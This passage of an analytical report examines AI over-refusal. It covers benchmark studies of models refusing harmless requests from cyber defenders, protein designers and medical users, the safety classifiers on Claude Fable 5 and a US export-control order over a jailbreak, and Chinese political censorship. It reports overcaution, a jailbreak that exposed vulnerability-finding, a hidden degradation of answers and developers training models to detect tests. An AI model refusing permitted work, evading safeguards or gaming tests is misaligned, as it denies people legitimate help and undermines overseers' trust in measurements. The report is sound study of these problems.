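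The two judges agreed closely on how often each model refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on how often it gave harmful answers (0.36). On one of the collections, one judge found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%. The limit on false refusals in a two-sided standard might therefore be easier to enforce than the limit on harm.

Even when the judges agree, a model's refusal rate depends on the choice of questions. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 1.6% on XSTest, while Teuken, a European model, had the highest rate on XSTest and an unremarkable one on OR-Bench. The XSTest rates may be too low. All of them correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 450, so the researchers seem to have divided refusals of harmless questions by the full set instead of the 250 harmless ones. If so, Teuken's published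 11% should be 20%.

Averages over all prompts also hide which subjects a model avoids. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a message in which the writer said they were proud to be Jewish.

### Whether a refusal survives rewording

Suppose a test has 100 harmless questions, each in 20 wordings. One model refuses five of the questions in every wording and answers the rest. Another refuses each question in just one of its wordings. Both have a false refusal rate of 5%.

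Users of the first model can't get answers on five subjects but can rely on it for the rest, while users of the second can get any answer by rewording but can't predict when they will have to. Unpredictable refusals are worse for software that sends requests automatically and can't reword them. If a task takes ten requests and each has an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of tasks will have at least one refusal.

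Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure this kind of inconsistency:

1. They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections, and produced five rewordings of each, for example by changing the tone or softening a keyword.
2. They kept a rewording if software rated its meaning as similar enough to the original, its characters as different enough, and its apparent risk as neither very low nor very high. This left roughly 10,000 prompts.
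3. They put every prompt to each model, with a fixed safety instruction, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".
4. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered.
5. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and each answered one.

The score for each pair is

0.4 × (difference in word meanings) + 0.1 × (difference in word probabilities) + 0.5 × (difference in how predictable the two texts are to the model)

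They averaged the score over the five pairs. The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts whose average is at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost exactly the same number of prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was about a hundred times higher. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are much more consistent. They also compared kinds of rewording for Mistral 7B, which refused 9.8% of one group that looked risky and only 4.2% of a group of close, low-risk rewordings. But the confusion rate was 28% for refusals in the first group and 59% in the second, so Mistral's refusals of plainly harmless prompts seem to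 have been the most arbitrary.

The confusion rate does not measure the share of questions for which a new wording changes the answer. The five answered prompts can come from anywhere in the collection, so some may ask something different from the refused one. The score also rises as the model processes two prompts more differently, which it could do because the prompts themselves differ. A simpler measure would use the groups of rewordings to count how many wordings of each original question a model refuses. This would show directly whether a model is more like the first or the second in the example.

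### Students defending a network

Over-refusal is a particular problem for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, treated every request as legitimate because the students had permission to do the work.

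The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, although the study appeared in March 2026. Judging by the total, each request got only one answer, so the models may have received different requests, which could explain part of the difference in their refusal rates.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
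| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers also looked for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests with such a word and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. But these rates imply that about 5% of requests contained any of the words, so roughly seven out of eight refusals had another cause. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of the whole request, but hardly better than chance from the attack words and claims of authorisation. The models therefore seem to have reacted to how much a request resembled an attack overall, which fits the earlier finding that safety training can link refusal to harmless parts of harmful requests.

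Models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, a blue team (the defenders) or something similar, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements and asked again, the first rate fell to 13.7%. A likely reason is that attackers also claim to have permission, so models have learned to associate the claim with attacks. The models refused 50% of requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission, but the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

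Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" and "could be misused". In a sample of 200 answers, this method marked 50% as refusals, while people marked only 35%. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but the sample doesn't clearly support that. A random sample would have contained about 12% marked refusals, so this one must have included extra marked refusals. The reported agreement implies that people confirmed 65 of the 100 marked refusals and found 5 more among the other 100 answers. Applied to all 2,390 requests, those shares give about 190 correctly marked refusals and 105 missed ones, for a combined rate of about 12% again. The overall rate may therefore be roughly right even if a third of the marked refusals are mistakes, though five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate.

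The company's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and adds that vague, unusable answers would raise the figure, but the paper's 12.2% already includes those answers.

Campbell and colleagues argue that these refusals mainly burden defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards. That is probably true of skilled attackers. Beginning attackers may depend on the same commercial models as the students, and the study didn't measure how many beginners the refusals stopped.

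### Protein design in 2026

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The requests form 47 groups of three that set the same task for different target proteins. In one group, the three requests are to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and to a bacterial toxin that US rules control. The researchers call the human targets benign and the most dangerous targets dual-use.

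They also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose, which any safe model should refuse. They gave each model every request five times.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Clearly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
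| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Four of these models refused every clearly harmful request but also refused at least a third of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused almost as many harmful requests and hardly any benign ones. On this small test, both would meet limits like those in China's reference assessment, which call for refusing at least 95% of harmful requests and no more than 5% of benign ones. The other models therefore didn't need to refuse so many benign requests in order to refuse openly harmful ones.

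Weidener and colleagues rank the models by

*J* = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused.

Grok 4.20 scores highest at 0.79, while Kimi K2.6 scores only 0.04 despite refusing the most requests overall. This score is a better measure than the refusal rate alone, but it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though a molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of a treatment. If clearly harmful requests replace the dual-use ones, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, just behind Grok's 0.97.

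Refusals of benign requests more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Weidener and colleagues found no gain in safety, but their test could hardly have shown one, because the older model already refused all the dual-use and clearly harmful requests. The test didn't include jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the newer model resists them better.

Refusal rates also depend on the task. The four Claude models together refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. GPT-5.5 most often refused to write analysis scripts, rejecting 97% of such requests across all three kinds of target. A laboratory that links these steps in an automated process can lose the whole result to one refusal.

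The judges recorded a safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a filter with a few standard refusals rather than a judgement about each request. The rates therefore describe the service researchers reach through Anthropic's API, not necessarily the model behind it. In a smaller test of two of these models, a system prompt describing the user as a qualified biomedical researcher made little difference.

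### From test questions to everyday use

Old refusal rates are a poor guide to current models. Llama 2's 38% refusal rate on XSTest dates from 2023, and rates have since risen in some newer models and fallen in others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that three generations of small Llama models refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% of the harmless prompts about social groups, although they think refusal behavior stays much the same across generations of a model family. The rate changed even more between two successive versions of Claude Opus.

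A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses evasive answers. In Weidener and colleagues' test, the models refused 20% of benign requests and gave evasive or incomplete help with up to another 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few dual-use requests but answered only 16% of them in full and 64% in part. Partial answers may contain everything a researcher needs or nothing useful.

Most of these benchmarks also overstate how often people are refused in everyday use, because their makers choose prompts likely to provoke refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military rules, found few outright refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions (1.7%), and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six (1.1%). However, the refusals tended to concern high-stakes matters such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

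A system with a low average refusal rate in everyday use can still refuse a large share of legitimate requests from one profession. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of benign protein-design requests. If one request in 10,000 were of that kind, those refusals would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, too little to affect whether a system meets a limit on the average.

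## What happened to deployed systems under safety requirements

A released model's refusal count doesn't show why the company set its filters as it did. The reason could be a government demand, the company's own policy, or fear of bad publicity. In two cases, a government made a demand and outsiders could examine the product. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after researchers got past its safeguards, and Anthropic tightened them before the government lifted the restriction. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required chatbot companies to keep forbidden political content out of their answers.

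### Claude Fable 5 at its release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). A flagged request triggered a fallback, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

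Anthropic introduced these classifiers on its own judgement, without a government order, because it had concluded that the underlying model could give attackers serious help. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged may have been much smaller. For example, if every session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one flag.

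The average also hid a large difference between subjects. Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later acknowledged that Fable 5 had launched with "almost all biology queries blocked".

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for probably harmless requests that its classifiers block. A developer widens the margin by lowering a classifier's cut-off. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's margin as much larger than in any previous launch. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more accurate biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it lowered the cut-off first and worked on the better classifier afterwards. A company facing a legal deadline would probably be tempted to do the same.

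Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* describes reports of false alarms from researchers, developers and security specialists, including the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said that standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model the day after the release but worked normally by the time the article appeared. These anecdotes show that the classifiers made mistakes, but not how often.

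As a safeguard, Anthropic had planned to lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust what they were testing, a loss that a false refusal rate would not have measured. Within two days, Anthropic changed the safeguard to a visible classifier. An update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, dated 11 June, welcomes the change but adds that it doesn't fully repair the broken trust.

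### How much of Fable 5 users received

Independent testers soon found that the classifiers' effect depended on how a customer reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, while developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with the fallback on, second among the models tested. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. The same change lowered the model's score on the company's overall index, which covers many kinds of economically useful work, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. In these tests, the safeguards therefore hardly affected the average customer but made the model much less useful to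 a scientist who had not enabled the fallback.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested the model on eight medical and biological benchmarks through the API. They scored the answers against fixed keys and recorded refusals separately. Fable 5 refused no questions on two benchmarks and between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on each of the other six. The table shows three benchmarks that use written questions.

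| Benchmark | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, refusals counted as errors | Fable 5, answered questions only | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research papers) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |

Opus 4.8 and two other models refused at most 0.4% of these questions. Fable 5 had its highest refusal rate on RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. It refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and still refused 1,011 of those after the researchers reworded them in plainer language.

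Okonkwo and colleagues could not explain these refusals. Anthropic had described its biology classifier with an example about designing viruses, but most of the refused MedQA questions came from the basic-science part of the exam that medical students take. Anthropic's later statement about blocking almost all biology largely explains the refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues also found that no refused question had reached Opus 4.8, as expected with an API connection that has the fallback off.

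Turning on the fallback to Opus 4.8 would have recovered most of Fable 5's loss on MedQA. Of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed, it refused 222 and answered 36 wrongly. All three comparison models, including Opus 4.8, answered 215 of the 258 correctly, so Opus 4.8 could answer at least 179 of the refused questions. That would raise the score from 79.7% to about 94% or higher. A fallback loses more accuracy when the questions are hard. On MedXpertQA, Opus 4.8 scored 13 points below Fable 5's accuracy on the questions Fable 5 answered, though part of that difference could come from which questions Fable 5 refused.

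Other tests found frequent interventions outside medicine, too. The next table gives the share of sessions, tasks or questions that the safeguards affected.

| Source of the figure | Kind of work | Refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | All sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, before launch | Ten mixed tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with software tools | About 35% |
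| Coding-agent trials, published in August | Programming in restricted computer systems | 27.6%, at least in part |

The last row comes from *Permission Denied* (2026), in which Opus 4.8 handled 12.9% of the trials alone and shared another 14.7% with Fable 5. A programmer who starts a long job with the stronger model may get part of the work from the weaker one. The trials ran on systems with tightened permissions, which probably made the work look more like hacking than ordinary programming does.

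The classifiers also flagged material that seems to have little to do with weapons. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) ran identical reasoning problems with and without the fallback. The service solved 110 of 120 tasks with the fallback, as many as any model in the comparison, but without it refusals imposed what the paper calls a "sixteen-percent tax". Claude Opus 5, a newer model, refused every problem that required working out a rule from examples.

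### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including, according to DW, Anthropic's own employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, including American users.

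Fable 5 had recently done well on several safety measures. One outside tester found that it complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when they included any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. A programme that paid people to find weaknesses had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. These results covered known attacks and a limited search, and a new technique still emerged within days.

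Anthropic and the administration disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested the reported prompts on less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a graver account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic has reason to play down the problem and the administration to justify its order. Amazon's public statement gave no details that would settle the matter.

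Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier against the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also relies on Anthropic for this assessment. Neither account includes CAISI's methods or figures, so the assessment is weaker evidence than a published evaluation would be.

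The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that the models no longer needed an export licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

This requirement was ad hoc, with no published benchmark or pass mark, so it was not fully a proxy-metric standard. The closest thing to a proxy was the share of attempts using one known jailbreak technique that the classifier blocks. Anthropic presents this share, 99%, as a result, not as a target the government set. A developer can reach such a figure by blocking everything that resembles the technique, and the figure gives little information about whether the classifier would block a new one.

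### How much of the loss came from the order

The order caused the loss of access between 12 June and 1 July. Anthropic had been selling both models until the order arrived, and suspended them because it could not comply in any other way.

The order probably also made Fable 5 somewhat less useful after its return. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Anthropic routinely fixes reported jailbreaks, so it might have trained such a classifier without an order. But it considered this jailbreak minor, and it seems unlikely that it would have accepted more false alarms so quickly if Fable 5 had still been on sale. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, and none of the independent tests compared the same coding requests before and after the suspension.

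Most of the refusals that outsiders measured can't be attributed to the order. The biology restrictions were in place on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis had recorded its 8% figure before the launch. A researcher who looked only at Fable 5 in July and knew about the export controls could easily have attributed all of its refusals to the government.

The measured loss also depends on what counts as a mistake. In July, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Debugging, log analysis and incident response are benign, so the classifiers should allow them. Penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems, belongs to a group that Anthropic blocks on purpose because criminals do the same things. When the classifiers block a tester who has a signed contract, she loses a legitimate service, but Anthropic doesn't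 count the block as a false positive in its figures.

### Later changes to the safeguards

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It had rewritten the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden subjects, asked experts to comment on it and retrained the classifier. Users could now expect normal answers to most questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Flagged requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

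An 85% reduction in two months supports the earlier finding that better methods can avoid much of the over-refusal that crude ones produce. However, Anthropic did not report how much harmful and dual-use research the new classifier catches, saying only that it "would still generally trigger" on such research. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from moving the classifier's cut-off rather than from distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

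Professional biologists gained much less than everyone else. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Suppose 1,000 biology requests a day had triggered the fallback, 150 from professional researchers. The number of fallbacks could drop by 85% even if all 150 of those requests still went to the weaker model.

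Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the next change, the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The new model is better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. Even so, the company says the updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If the comparison with the launch covers coding, the extra false alarms that followed the order had disappeared within about two months. Anthropic didn't publish the rates, so its claim is hard to check.

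### Chinese chatbots and political questions

In China, the requirement has lasted longer and applies to a whole industry. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 forbid generative AI services from producing content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Public chatbots must pass a security assessment before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can penalise companies that break the rules.

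In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it had blocked. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. The table shows how often some of the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

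| Model | Year | Developed in | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 2023 | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | United States | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | United States | 0% |

The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, and some were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the GPT models' range, at about 8%. BaiChuan's rate may have been this low because it refused so many questions that it had fewer chances to be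 wrong. The study doesn't show whether the false answers were deliberate evasions or ordinary errors by models that knew little about the subject.

Pan and Xu considered several explanations other than regulation. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese-language training text were the only cause, the difference between languages should have been large. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about matters such as regulations and historical events that the government lets people discuss. If the cause were that Chinese developers had less money or skill, their models should have done worse on all political subjects.

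Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules took effect, which allows a rough comparison over time. It refused far fewer questions than the Chinese models released later. However, it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

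In a 2025 report on a campaign against the misuse of AI, quoted by Pan and Xu, the Cyberspace Administration said that companies had strengthened their filtering of sensitive content and improved the software that blocks it. The regulator has an interest in claiming results, but its statement is more direct evidence that companies responded to regulation than a difference in refusal rates is.

### Blocking outside the model

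A model might avoid a political subject because its training data contained nothing about it. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet, so missing data would explain the small gap on less sensitive questions as well as regulation does. A study of the services built around the models helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. The researchers wrote 80 sensitive queries with the help of three experts, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed each version into each website five times, as a person would, for a total of 6,000 tests. During the tests, the researchers intercepted the data sent between the website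 and their computer.

Researchers found that services blocked content at three points: when the user sent a query, when the service searched the web, and when the model produced its answer. In some cases, the service sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer and then replaced it with an error message. Missing training data can't explain those cases, because the model was able to answer and the company prevented the user from reading the result.

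The location of the filter also affected how predictable the service was. In four of the five services, the filter on queries consistently blocked the same ones, but filtering of finished answers was much less consistent, so a user could get an answer on one attempt and an error on the next.

Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, which may not include every filter on the public websites. In manual tests, they saw services end and delete whole conversations, but their refusal rates don't count this. The rates may therefore understate the restrictions people in China experience.

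### The effect on ordinary tasks in China

The Chinese rules are meant to stop systems from discussing Liu Xiaobo, so the lost answer is the purpose of the rule and not a side effect of measuring safety badly. Political control also differs from preventing weapons or cyberattacks, so the refusal rates in Pan and Xu's table can't be applied to safety rules elsewhere. The rates are relevant here only if the filters also block permitted questions.

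When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong. A filter that treats a tourist's question as political has the same defect as one that blocks a question about killing a Python process. But one refusal doesn't show how often DeepSeek refuses ordinary questions, and the 30 less sensitive questions were still about politics. Ablove and colleagues chose all of their queries to provoke censorship, so their tests don't measure refusals in ordinary use either.

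Other evidence suggests that the damage to everyday use is limited. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, two Qwen models refused less than 1% of harmless prompts. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese models rival popular American ones in benchmark rankings. Those rankings make a severe loss of general ability unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one, since nobody knows how good the same models would have been without political requirements. Benchmarks also usually test the model without the filters on its public website.

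None of this evidence shows the effects of the 95% and 5% limits in GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Ablove and colleagues had finished their measurements by then, and three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023. The systems in these studies were subject to the older, vaguer requirement to keep forbidden content out.

### Comparisons that could isolate a requirement's effect

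A better study of Fable 5 would have started before the order, running the same set of coding requests several times between 9 and 12 June and several times again after 1 July. Repetition matters because the model's answers vary. In the reasoning test that used identical prompts, Fable 5 reproduced its earlier answer only 86% of the time within hours, so about 14% of answers would differ even if the safeguards had not changed.

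The researcher would also have needed another company's model for comparison, in case the whole industry became more cautious that month. An OpenAI model would have been the obvious choice, but DW reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so comparing their answers would show how much usefulness Fable 5 loses to its safeguards, but not how much of that loss the government caused. Outsiders could not make this comparison because Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 to the public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known reasoning tests, wouldn't run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because a new security policy let Anthropic keep all prompts for 30 days, and the foundation wanted to protect its secret questions.

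Some Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to run, so a researcher could ask a model the same questions on a private computer and on the company's public website. Comparing the answers would show what the website's filters remove, but not what the company changed in training. The researcher could come closer to testing the new standard by putting Pan and Xu's questions, along with several hundred ordinary requests for translations, recipes and code, to models released before and after November 2025.

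The assessment and registration duties cover most public chatbots but perhaps not tools that one company sells to another for internal use. If a product of each kind uses the same model, comparing how they handle harmless requests could also show the effect of the assessment. The comparison would be fairest on tasks that both kinds of customer want done the same way, such as correcting a program or summarising a contract.

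## Standards designed to protect usefulness

A rule-maker can protect usefulness by measuring it, making the safety test harder to game, or relying less on a single number. Regulators and companies already use some of these designs, though often in other industries. The rest are only proposals.

| Design | Where it is in use | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on false refusals | China's reference test for chatbots | Developers can meet one, but its effect as a rule is unknown |
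| Hidden or rotating questions | AILuminate | They prevent direct training on the questions |
| Severity scale for jailbreaks | Nowhere yet | Worked examples only |
| Verified access | Claude Mythos 5, for a small group | Anthropic gives no waiting times or rejection rates |
| Rules about management | Food safety, industrial safety, pollution | Larger cuts in toxic releases |
| Safety cases | Safety-critical industries, and recently OpenAI | OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases |
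| Purpose clauses and scheduled review | Many laws | Very little on purpose clauses, mixed on reviews |

### Limits on false refusals

A limit on false refusals rules out the easiest way to meet a safety limit, which is to lower a filter's cut-off. In the earlier filter example, lowering the cut-off blocked 5% of legitimate requests, while a better filter blocked 1%. A standard that also capped false refusals at 2% would allow only the better filter.

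In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco make the general case for using several measures that constrain one another. Hiring software, in their example, needs separate measures of accuracy, selection rates across groups, and performance on different sets of applicants. They warn against combining such measures into one score, because a gain on one can hide a loss on another. For example, if a chatbot's score averaged the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of legitimate requests it answers, a chatbot that refuses every harmful request and 40% of legitimate ones would score 80%, the same as one that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of legitimate ones.

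The experiments described earlier suggest that developers can meet both limits, since better training often removed false refusals with little loss of safety. They don't show how companies respond when a regulator limits false refusals. The Chinese standard sets such a limit at 5%, but the studies of Chinese chatbots don't test its effect.

How well the limit protects users depends on which legitimate requests the test includes, because a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse most requests from one profession. A proposal for self-driving cars addresses the same problem. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) reports that the campaign group Families for Safe Streets wants these cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe than human drivers in any set of conditions the cars are approved for.

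Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes per million trips in any weather. A self-driving car makes 95% of its trips in clear weather, with 5 crashes per million, and the rest in snow, with 105. Its average is 10, so it is ten times safer than people overall but more dangerous than they are in snow. A chatbot's false refusal rate could likewise be low on average but high for one profession, so a standard could limit the rate to 3% on average and 10% for any profession.

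Limits for each group require many more questions. Suppose a test has 50 questions for each of 20 professions, and a chatbot's true rate of false refusals is 5% for every profession. The chatbot would exceed the 10% limit for at least one profession more than half the time, just by chance. With 200 questions per profession, or 4,000 in all, that risk falls to about 2%.

A provider can game a limit on false refusals by giving empty answers. If the assessor counts only refusals, an answer that just says "consult a professional" passes, so the assessor also has to judge whether each answer helps. A provider could also relax its filter only on the subjects in the test. Drawing questions from real traffic would make this harder, although the sample would miss people who gave up on the service after too many refusals.

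### Hidden and rotating tests

Withholding test questions keeps developers from training on them. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data. They call withheld and frequently updated tests necessary, but think such tests only delay the next failure, because developers will keep adapting to whatever raises their scores.

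Keeping test questions hidden does little to stop models from recognising a test by its style. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass the body's assessment before being offered in the US. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, welcomes the proposal and wants the testing to be transparent and independent. A reader objects in a comment below the post that developers would train models to detect any test whose procedure is fixed in advance. The reader concludes that tests will have to be "opaque and adaptive", and that other people will call such tests unaccountable.

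A hidden test also becomes less secret with each use if its questions pass through the developer's servers, because the developer can see them there. Suppose each assessment draws 300 questions at random from a bank of 10,000. After ten assessments, the developer would have seen about 26% of the bank. Replacing old questions helps, but the new ones may be easier or harder, which would make scores from different years hard to compare.

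How much predictability developers lose depends on how much the assessor hides. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staffer, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved for release in the US. The essay attributed part of this uncertainty to a classified testing programme and predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. The government instead let Fable 5 return within weeks, but developers still learned little about what would satisfy it next time.

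An assessor can avoid most of this uncertainty by publishing the subjects, the marking rules and the pass mark, and hiding only the questions, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam. Releasing retired questions would also let outsiders check the marking. Researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks through such checks.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

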